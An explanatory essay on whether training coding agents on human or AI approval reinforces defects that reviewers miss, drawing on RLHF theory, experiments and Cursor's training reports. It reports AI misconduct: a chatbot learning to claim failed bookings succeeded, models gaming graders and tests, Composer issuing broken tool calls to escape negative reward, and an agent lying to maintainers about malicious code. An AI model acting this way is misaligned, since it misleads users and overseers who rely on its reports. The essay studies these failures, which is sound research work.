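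The proof covers a simplified model with a single task. But Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. If it already followed one much more often than the other, giving it half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both. This didn't always happen, and in some cases half rewards worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

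As an agent improves, its average approval rate rises, and fewer kinds of defect get approved more often than that average. Once reviewers approve 95% of its changes, training reinforces only defects that they catch less than 5% of the time. There may be few of these, but they are the ones that reviewers are worst at finding.

### Surviving faults, learned habits and deception

Defects can survive review even if the author has learned nothing about reviewers. The two-thirds figure above would be the same for a human programmer or an untrained agent, because it depends entirely on which defects the reviewers caught. Finding many hard-to-spot defects in approved changes is therefore not evidence that training taught an agent to produce them.

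Training can also give an agent a habit, such as writing longer changes, that leads reviewers to catch a smaller share of defects. The habit only has to correlate with reward. The model doesn't need to represent the reviewer or aim to get defects past review.

To deceive a reviewer deliberately, a model would have to predict what the reviewer will notice and choose its change based on that prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning pushes models towards this behaviour, because working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward. It cites earlier findings that reasoning about the grader became more common as OpenAI trained its o3 model, and that models trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they intended to reward hack.

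A defect does the same damage to the shop's customers in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If only the reviewers are at fault, better reviewing is enough. A learned habit might stop winning approval once reviewers know about it, at least until further training. A model that deliberately aims at approval could adapt to the improved reviewing straight away.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

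*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a closely related problem mathematically. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that these people see everything the AI does, but this paper assumes that they see only part of it and have to guess the rest.

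Everything the AI might do then has two values. One is its true value, *G*. The other, *G*<sub>obs</sub>, is the value that an evaluator expects after seeing only part of what happened. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy, or way of acting, with the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub>. That is the policy that looks best, which may not be the one that is best. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

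overestimation error = *G*<sub>obs</sub> − *G*, or zero if that is negative

underestimation error = *G* − *G*<sub>obs</sub>, or zero if that is negative

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if, compared with the truly best policy, evaluators overestimate it by more on average and it looks better to them. It shows "overjustification" if evaluators underestimate it by less than the best policy but it actually performs worse. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

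Their main theorem concerns cases where the truly best policy isn't among those that look best. If RLHF then produces a policy that isn't truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, so its gap is larger. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

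For code review, let a sound change be worth 1 and a faulty one 0, and let approval mean that the reviewer values the change at 1. The average overestimation error is then the share of all submitted changes that receive a false approval. Suppose an agent can learn either of two policies:

| Per 100 changes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 80 | 75 |
| Faulty changes (detection rate) | 20 (60%) | 25 (20%) |
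| Approvals | 88 | 95 |
| False approvals | 8 | 20 |

More of policy A's changes are sound, but policy B wins more approvals. If A is the best the agent can do, B meets the definition of deceptive inflation. If the agent could learn to make all 100 changes sound, it would win 100 approvals, and the best policy would also be the most approved.

The definition doesn't refer to what goes on inside the model. Emmons, a co-author of the paper, says in Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that this was intentional. An agent that learns by trial and error to leave people with worse beliefs, and gains from it, counts as deceptive whether or not it can reason about those people. "Deceptive inflation" therefore covers learned habits as well as deliberate deception. But Filan points out that an agent can mislead people without meeting the definition if the truly best policy would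 mislead them more.

The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. This fits the faulty invoice, which no one can see from the diff alone, but it fits less well when a defect is in plain view and six out of ten reviewers notice it. The theorem also describes the end point of training with unlimited data, which a real agent may never reach.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on toy problems in which a simulated evaluator saw only a log of the agent's work. In one, the agent learned to hide failures if the evaluator wasn't suspicious enough of gaps in the log, and it switched between honest and deceptive behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. In a separate test of four cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three. But that version had an exact description of what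 the evaluator would believe after each possible log, which nobody has for a human reviewer.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, has long made a broader version of this argument. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two scenarios. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and easily measured goals crowd out more important ones that are harder to measure. In code review, approval is the easily measured goal, and it could crowd out correctness.

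In the discussion below the post, Carl Shulman quotes an earlier text in which Christiano imagines an AI rewarded for what people see through sensors. What reaches the sensors is far less constrained than the state of the world, so controlling the sensors can be the easier way to produce a good impression. The weak point in the incentive argument is that sound code always earns at least as much approval as faulty code, but an agent may still find it easier to learn to make code look sound than to write sound code.

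*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the first scenario is likely enough to worry about, though its author doesn't consider any of the objections decisive. It summarises the worry as optimisation continuing long after the measure stops tracking what people want. On this view, training on approval could improve an agent's code for a long time before doing any harm.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued that RLHF gives a model an incentive to score highly, not to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano also warned that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The argument about code review doesn't depend on his much larger conclusions,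 which included "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

One of his examples did involve code maintainers. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then lied to the maintainers about it. If the account is right, the agent deceived them deliberately. But it was trying to complete the challenge, so the incident doesn't show that training on reviewers' approval taught it to deceive reviewers.

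### Replies to the argument

The most obvious objection is that reviewers approve correct code too. In the simple model, no faulty change can earn more reward than a sound one, so a capable agent may just learn to write better code, as the strong agent in the table above does. This objection is convincing for defects that reviewers often catch and for agents that are usually right. It is weaker for defects that reviewers almost never catch, because repairing them earns almost no extra reward. A weak agent may also stop improving before it becomes a strong one.

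A second reply is that a defect that passes review may later cause a failure, and the team may revert the change. Suppose this happens with probability *r*, soon enough to affect training, and is penalised as heavily as a rejection. A repair then earns *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. If *r* is 30%, repairing the easily caught defect earns 0.72 and repairing the hard-to-spot one earns 0.44. The first is worth 1.6 times as much as the second, instead of three times.

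But defects that reviewers overlook may also be slow to appear in use. If *r* is 30% for defects that reviewers catch easily and only 5% for those they tend to miss, the rewards for the two repairs are 0.72 and 0.24, and the ratio is three again. Later signals help most when they come from a source that misses different defects than reviewers do. An automated test of the shop's invoices would restore the full incentive to repair that fault.

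The third reply is that training can reinforce only what an agent already does at least occasionally. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this. If the proxy reward is wrong only about outputs that are very unlikely at the start, training on it gives nearly the same result as training on the true reward. But the proof's threshold for "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially with training time.

This is a good reason to doubt that an agent would stumble on an elaborate scheme. Christiano argued similarly, in reply to Shulman, that most plausible routes to corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages that a weaker AI could recognise and give a low reward. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. It is much weaker against ordinary habits. Any agent already writes changes of different lengths and makes mistakes that are more or less noticeable, so training has plenty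 of variation to select from at the start.

Developers can also improve the reward itself. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano is much less confident about superintelligence, and thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling it.

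### Telling improvement from exploitation

A rise in approval doesn't show whether training favours defects that reviewers miss, since both sides expect approval to rise. A fall in the share of defects that reviewers catch doesn't show it either. Suppose an agent submits 200 changes before training and 200 afterwards, and reviewers catch 60% of one kind of defect and 20% of the other throughout.

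| | Before training | After: better code | After: more hidden defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Changes with easily caught defects | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Changes with hard-to-spot defects | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Approvals | 160 | 184 | 176 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 27% | 24% |
| False approvals | 60 | 44 | 76 |

In both outcomes, approvals rise and the detection rate falls by a similar amount. In the "better code" column, the rate falls only because the agent has stopped making its most noticeable mistakes. The two outcomes differ in their numbers of sound changes and false approvals, and counting these requires a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the reviewers.

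Evidence for the worry would therefore be a rise in false approvals per 100 submitted changes on comparable tasks after training on approval. The evidence would be stronger if a copy of the same model, trained for as long on a reward that reflected true correctness, showed no such rise. Without that comparison, something else about the training could have caused the rise. Researchers have since run broadly similar experiments with human evaluators.

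If correctness rose along with approval and false approvals fell, including among defects that reviewers rarely catch, that would be evidence against this hypothesis. A short training run that showed no harm would be weaker evidence, because Shang and colleagues' result implies that rare behaviour can matter more as training continues. A run with a very strong agent on easy tasks would also be weaker evidence, because almost every attempt would be sound and there would be few defects to reinforce.

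Showing deliberate deception would take a further test, in which researchers change what the model believes about its reviewers but keep the task the same. If the model makes more hard-to-spot mistakes only when it believes the reviewers will miss them, a fixed habit would not explain the difference well. The test could still miss a deceptive model that recognised the experiment and behaved well during it.

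## Training experiments with human evaluators

One published experiment has tested on real people whether a code-writing model can learn to win approval without getting better at its task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small model to write programs, rewarding it for passing tests rather than for winning reviewers' approval. People approved more of its programs after the training, but hardly any more of them worked. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and other researchers have since disputed how far its findings apply to ordinary training.

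### A stand-in for hurried checking

The model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by 2026 standards. Wen and colleagues first trained it to imitate sample solutions from APPS, a collection of programming-contest puzzles. The puzzles have an average of 34 tests each, and they counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle.

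Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than a few people can give, so Wen and colleagues looked for an automatic substitute. In a pilot study, they found that people checked a program mainly by running a few simple tests of their own (2.4 on average) and avoided complicated inputs. So they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle and 0 if it didn't. The easiest tests were the ones that the model's early attempts passed most often.

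This reward resembled human judgement fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63, and true correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. Whether a program passed two easy tests therefore predicted human approval better than whether it worked.

### More approval, but no more correct programs

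The evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Wen and colleagues hired twenty but dropped those who cheated or checked carelessly in a training round. The evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program solved its puzzle, and could write tests and run the program. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and none of them saw the same puzzle twice. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9 and an incorrect one $1, so the evaluators had more reason to look carefully than most participants in the planted-defect experiments.

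Wen and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on questions about long stories, with 35 other evaluators who had three minutes per question. They tried two rewards, one from a model trained to predict people's verdicts on this task and the other from a model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| | Programs | Story questions, task-specific reward | Story questions, general reward |
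|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +14.3 points | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False approvals, as a share of wrong outputs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 90% | 71% | 76% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. If it had not changed at all for programs, each extra approval of a faulty program would have added a wrong verdict, and each extra approval of a sound one would have removed one. Approvals rose by 14.3 per 100 programs and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so practically all of the extra approvals went to faulty programs. The incentive argument predicts this rise in false approvals for a weak agent.

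The evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. But they had only 600 seconds per program, so they couldn't have spent much longer on programs that were harder to check.

The statistical evidence for programs is weak because it comes from only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For the story questions, the p-value was 0.003 with either reward.

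### How the programs changed

Wen and colleagues compared the programs with the evaluators' explanations of their verdicts. Before reinforcement learning, a faulty program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. Afterwards, some faulty programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

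The faulty programs had also become harder to read. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, which the program was likely to pass. In one example, the new program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The old program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its code was clearly organised and the mistake was easy to spot.

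Easily caught mistakes became rarer while the share of correct programs stayed about the same, so mistakes that are harder to catch must have become more common.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that a program written to pass two simple tests will usually pass other simple tests too. The model never encountered the evaluators during training, and the results can be explained without assuming it had any idea what a person would check. The behavior could be a learned habit that involves no deliberate deception.

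They also tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but not much better than guessing on this one. We would expect this result if the model did not intend to deceive, but the method could also have missed a different kind of deception.

### A comparison model trained on correctness

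Reinforcement learning might have made the programs more misleading regardless of the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model on true correctness, rewarding it for passing all of a puzzle's tests instead of just the two easiest. People then judged its programs for 160 of the study's 250 puzzles.

This version did write more correct programs. False approvals rose much less than under the two-test reward, and the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. So the two-test reward probably caused most of the damage.

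The comparison also suggests that a company with good tests could avoid much of this problem, because the rewards differed only in how thoroughly the tests covered each puzzle. But the puzzles had about 34 tests each and a precise statement of what the program should do, and few real pull requests have either.

### The critique

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) object that the training set-up made misleading output much more likely than normal RLHF would. They had planned to build on the experiment, but found problems when they ran its code.

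Their main evidence concerns the story questions. The code cut each story off so early that, by their estimate, the model lacked the information it needed in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, wasn't given the story. The trained model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

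Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and made the model reason before it answered. In this setup, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they still found no reward hacking. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned so little, but something about the older model or its instructions must have contributed to the hacking. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported the weaker result that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study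 with people, so nobody knows whether any of the new runs would have misled evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues found similar but milder problems in the programming half. The model saw only the first 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each puzzle, which cut off the end of about a third of them. Its answers were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have led it to write dense code. That would help to explain why the programs became harder to read. They didn't rerun the programming half, partly because their computing budget was small, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect there.

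### The authors' reply

The December 2025 version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They argue that people with a few minutes can't check a long article, so a reward model that isn't given the article is a reasonable imitation of them. For programs, they say, the equivalent limit is the time people have to write tests. They also argue that cutting off long inputs is common because only the largest companies can afford to train on very long texts.

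Much of the disagreement is about the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues had presented their results as a side effect of standard practice, in contrast to earlier work that deliberately produced misleading models. Chandna and colleagues think that a set-up in which the model usually can't find the right answer belongs with the earlier work. Wen and colleagues answer that they never told the model to deceive anyone, never showed it examples of deception and never explicitly rewarded deception. They stand by their claim but accept that people could define "unintended" differently.

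The defence of the reward model is reasonable because real evaluators often lack information, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model answering the question. A coding agent can usually read the whole task and repository, even if its reviewer reads only the diff.

### What survives for code

The programming result holds up better than the one for story questions. Most of the puzzles were complete, and the reward, though crude, depended on whether the program worked. The comparison model also weakens the critique. If Wen and colleagues trained it with the same length limits, as seems likely, those limits can't be the whole explanation, because its performance improved and it misled people much less. A rerun with longer limits and new evaluators would settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

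Even if the result is sound, the model's reward came from tests, not from reviewers' approval. This matters most for readability, because a test gives the same result for clear code and tangled code, so writing code that was harder to read didn't reduce the reward. Real reviewers comment mostly on maintainability, so an agent trained on their approval might well learn to write more clearly.

The model exploited the evaluators' reliance on a few simple tests. The evaluators judged short, self-contained programs with no description, earlier comments or other files. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an agent would learn to write longer changes or more reassuring descriptions, or to leave faults outside the diff.

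The model was also weak. Chandna and colleagues measured its accuracy before reinforcement learning at 35%. A stronger model given the same reward might simply have solved more of the puzzles.

The ten-minute limit is a weaker objection than it seems. A program of 384 tokens has perhaps 40 lines, so the evaluators reviewed roughly 250 lines an hour. That is slower than the maximum speed Smart Bear recommended, although the evaluators also had to understand the puzzle in that time.

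### Simulated users and failures they could not see

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used approval as the reward, but the approval came from simulated users. Carroll later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, so the critics don't doubt that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead, but they question how strongly it does so with ordinary paid evaluators.

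Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then used the updated chatbot in the next round.

None of the tasks involved code, but one resembles a review in which the reviewer sees only part of the result. The user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted the error. Over the rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.

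Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well on this task, but it learned the new behaviour within a few rounds. The method relied on random variation in the chatbot's replies, but evidently needed only a little.

The researchers then tried to fix this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the outright lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter had removed the harmful behaviour that was easier to recognise, much as code reviewers reject the defects that are easier to see.

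In a separate task, users asked a chatbot for advice about their problems, and only some of them rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and to behave well with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model.

Williams and colleagues point out that this kind of targeting is harder with paid evaluators, because the model usually has no information about who will judge it and can learn only what works on average. In code review, an agent's ability to target a reviewer would depend on whether it sees information about them, such as their name and earlier comments.

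The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including the ones who rewarded bad behaviour. The study shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues say that a version with real users would be very costly and might be unethical, given some of the advice the chatbot learned to give. A code-review version would be easier to justify, since researchers could keep the faulty programs out of use.

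### AI judges in place of people

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) proposes merged pull requests and positive review comments as natural rewards for coding agents, but does not report training an agent on them. Nobody appears to have trained an agent this way in a controlled experiment and then counted the defects that the reviewers missed. Most of the later experiments use another AI model as the judge, which is much cheaper than using a person.

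*The Verification Horizon* has the closest result on length. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages and used AI judges to score the pages. The first judges worked from fixed screenshots and source code and couldn't operate the page. They gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write more and more of it. When the team switched to a judge that clicked through the page in a browser, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks.

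Training on a reviewer's verdict can make code longer for no good reason, at least when the reviewer is an AI model. The AI judges apparently took length as a sign of quality. Human reviewers have a different weakness, in that they find a smaller share of the defects in large changes, but they may also reject a change because they dislike its size. The result doesn't show that padding helped the models get faults accepted.

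*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed graders, describes an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into AI judges and trained models against those judges. The models learned to exploit six of the biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to find. A weakness in human reviewers might likewise go unexploited if an agent's normal work rarely touches on it. If so, agents are more likely to exploit reviewers' reactions to length and description style than to unusual features, because every change has a length and a description style.

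Better judges only partly solve the problem. *Checking the Checkers* also reports on models trained to answer medical questions, where an AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. Under a strong judge, there was no such trend. Yet when other judges compared whole answers without the list, they preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which probably describes the same training runs, attributes this to flaws the list didn't cover. A careful reviewer with an incomplete idea of what to check could miss flaws in the same way.

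An older experiment suggests that people can't always easily spot the errors that fool an AI judge, which makes results with AI judges more relevant to human review. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers deliberately trained a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to maths problems, with an automated checker as its opponent. Over successive rounds, its mistakes became more localised and harder to spot for people with limited time. Because the researchers wanted this model to mislead, the experiment doesn't measure how often misleading output arises by accident. It does show that training against a machine evaluator can make a model better at misleading people, as Wen and colleagues also found with their two tests.

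### Agents that write their own tests

Some reviewers in the experiments by Spadini and colleagues relied too much on the tests that came with a change. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training lets a model benefit from writing its own tests. The model, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming task and earned reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and earned more reward if the program passed those tests.

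The reward did not measure how much the tests covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by separating the reward for writing tests from the success of the later program. Instead, an overseer judged how useful the tests would be at the time they were written. The model then had no reason to write tests that made its next step easier, and its programs did much better on the held-back tests, although its measured reward was lower.

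The method prevents only tricks that need two or more steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. A fault that a reviewer overlooks in a single change is a one-step problem, so the method wouldn't remove the incentive described for code review. The method could help if an agent's early changes made its later ones harder to check.

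Habits learned from a faulty reward can also spread to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles in which they could cheat by overriding the code that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks, the models couldn't cheat in the same way, but some wrote programs that worked only for the tests they could see. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of this behaviour rose from 3% to 38%. An agent could therefore bring such a habit to code review without having trained on a reviewer's approval, and a company that found the habit might wrongly blame training on approval.

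### Training on engineers' reactions

The strongest evidence that human feedback can improve code comes from the Qwen Team, which collected about 125,000 records of senior software engineers at its company working with a coding assistant. Another model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative. A reply such as "no, revert it" was negative, while accepting the work and asking for something new could count as positive.

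After the opening request, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. More than half of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the task, so this feedback contained a lot of information about whether the code worked.

The team then trained one model to imitate the assistant's work, and another to move towards responses that engineers liked and away from those they disliked. The second model solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for the first. On an internal benchmark of software tasks, the second scored 28.1% and the first 14.8%. These gains were in correctness as measured by tests, so the second model had learned more than how to please engineers.

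This counts against the idea that training on people's reactions inevitably favours hidden faults. But these engineers were using the code, and many would have discovered a fault when they ran it, whereas a reviewer may approve a diff without running it. The training also used a fixed collection of past conversations, so the model could not try something new and learn whether engineers would accept it. The team chose not to train a reward model on the feedback, because it expected a stronger agent to exploit the difference between such a model and what users want.

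The team didn't measure how many faults the engineers overlooked, or whether the faults that remained after training were harder to notice. An engineer who missed a bug and moved on to the next request would have left a neutral or even approving reply, and the training had no other information about that bug.

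## A developer's report on training a coding agent from user responses

The Qwen Team trained on conversations that engineers had already finished. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains a model on how users respond, releases the new version within hours, and trains again on the responses to that version. A habit that pleases users, or helps the agent avoid a bad mark, can therefore grow from one version to the next.

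Cursor's account describes its own product, and the company chose which results and failures to publish. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, would not describe the reward used in the main training when interviewed on Sequoia Capital's podcast (*How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*). The training described here took place before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and before the product became Grok Build that November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

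### Tab and the reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a small model that predicts a user's next edit as they type. Users press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of acceptances and rejections to learn from.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns an average of

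0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations. If the 28% is a relative increase, users would still accept about 30 of them, but they would reject about 49 instead of 70. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which Cursor wanted because unwanted suggestions distract people. The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

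### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, with what they call "real-time RL". The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its own tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

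The speed matters because the training method works best on attempts by the version of the model it is updating. Cursor says that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users. The share of the agent's edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. Persistence and dissatisfaction are close to what the training rewarded, so these gains show that the method improved the measures it targeted, but not that the code contained fewer faults.

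Most of Composer's training uses simulated tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for code that is correct, succinct and consistent with good engineering practice. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied some of the infrastructure, calls live training the "cherry on top". In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences, whereas a live request produces only one attempt.

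Composer is therefore more like the strong agent in the incentive argument than the weak one, so its training is likely to reinforce few kinds of faulty edits.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

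Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A genuine attempt then averages −0.6 on a task with a 20% chance of success and 0.6 on a task with an 80% chance. A broken call scores 0 because the example never reaches the training data, so it beats a genuine attempt only on tasks that the agent will probably fail, which is where Cursor saw it.

A discarded example can't directly reinforce anything. Training probably made genuine attempts at hard tasks less common because they kept earning negative rewards, and broken calls took their place. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but they offer no evidence of intent, and this process doesn't require it.

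Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. It doesn't say how it noticed them, but they are easy to count. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes alerts that go off when tool-call errors rise well above the usual rate for a given tool and model. Such an alert would probably have detected the habit.

### Questions in place of risky edits

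Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and one of its tests checks that the model doesn't start editing when a user has only asked a question. But the reward never penalised asking too often. Under Tab's simplified reward, making a suggestion earns more than staying silent once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Jackson and colleagues write that in Composer's reward "the incentive never reverses", because of a quirk they don't explain further. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published either formula.

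In both cases, Composer learned to avoid being judged. A broken call removed the attempt from the training data, and a question left the user with no edit to reject, so nobody approved faulty code. The cases are good evidence that training on live responses can make even a capable agent habitually exploit a gap in the reward, but they don't show that the agent learned which faults people overlook. Wen and colleagues found something closer to that with their evaluators.

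### Would hidden faults have shown up?

Both habits changed numbers that Cursor could track without knowing whether any code was correct. More undetected faults might not change any such numbers, or might even improve the ones Cursor reported.

If 800 of every 1,000 edits persisted before training, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to about 818. The extra 18 could be sound edits that replaced faulty ones, or edits whose faults had become harder to notice. In both cases, persistence would rise and complaints would fall.

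Heule and Katz describe how Cursor judges changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and the user's code. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed periods. Cursor also uses a language model to read users' replies for signs of success or failure. Moving on to the next feature is a strong sign of success, and pasting in a stack trace (the error report a program produces when it crashes) is a reliable sign of failure. But a user who overlooks a bug also moves on to the next feature, as in the Qwen Team's records.

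Like code survival, the Keep Rate would miss the online shop's faulty invoice, even after a customer complained and the programmer corrected the invoicing program, because all of Composer's lines would still be in place.

Bugs that surface late are also hard to train on. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 versions in a week, so a bug that surfaces after a week would come from a model that users no longer have. Training on a report of that bug would mean using old data, which Cursor tries to avoid.

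The company expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Judging finished results could expose faults that appear only when the whole program runs, but it could also give users much more code to check at once. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in large changes.

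Before each release, Cursor runs a check that doesn't depend on users. CursorBench is a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' sessions, with a median of 181 changed lines in the reference solutions. Cursor uses it to measure correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with people. The score would probably fall if live training made Composer wrong more often, but it could stay the same if hidden faults replaced an equal number of obvious ones.

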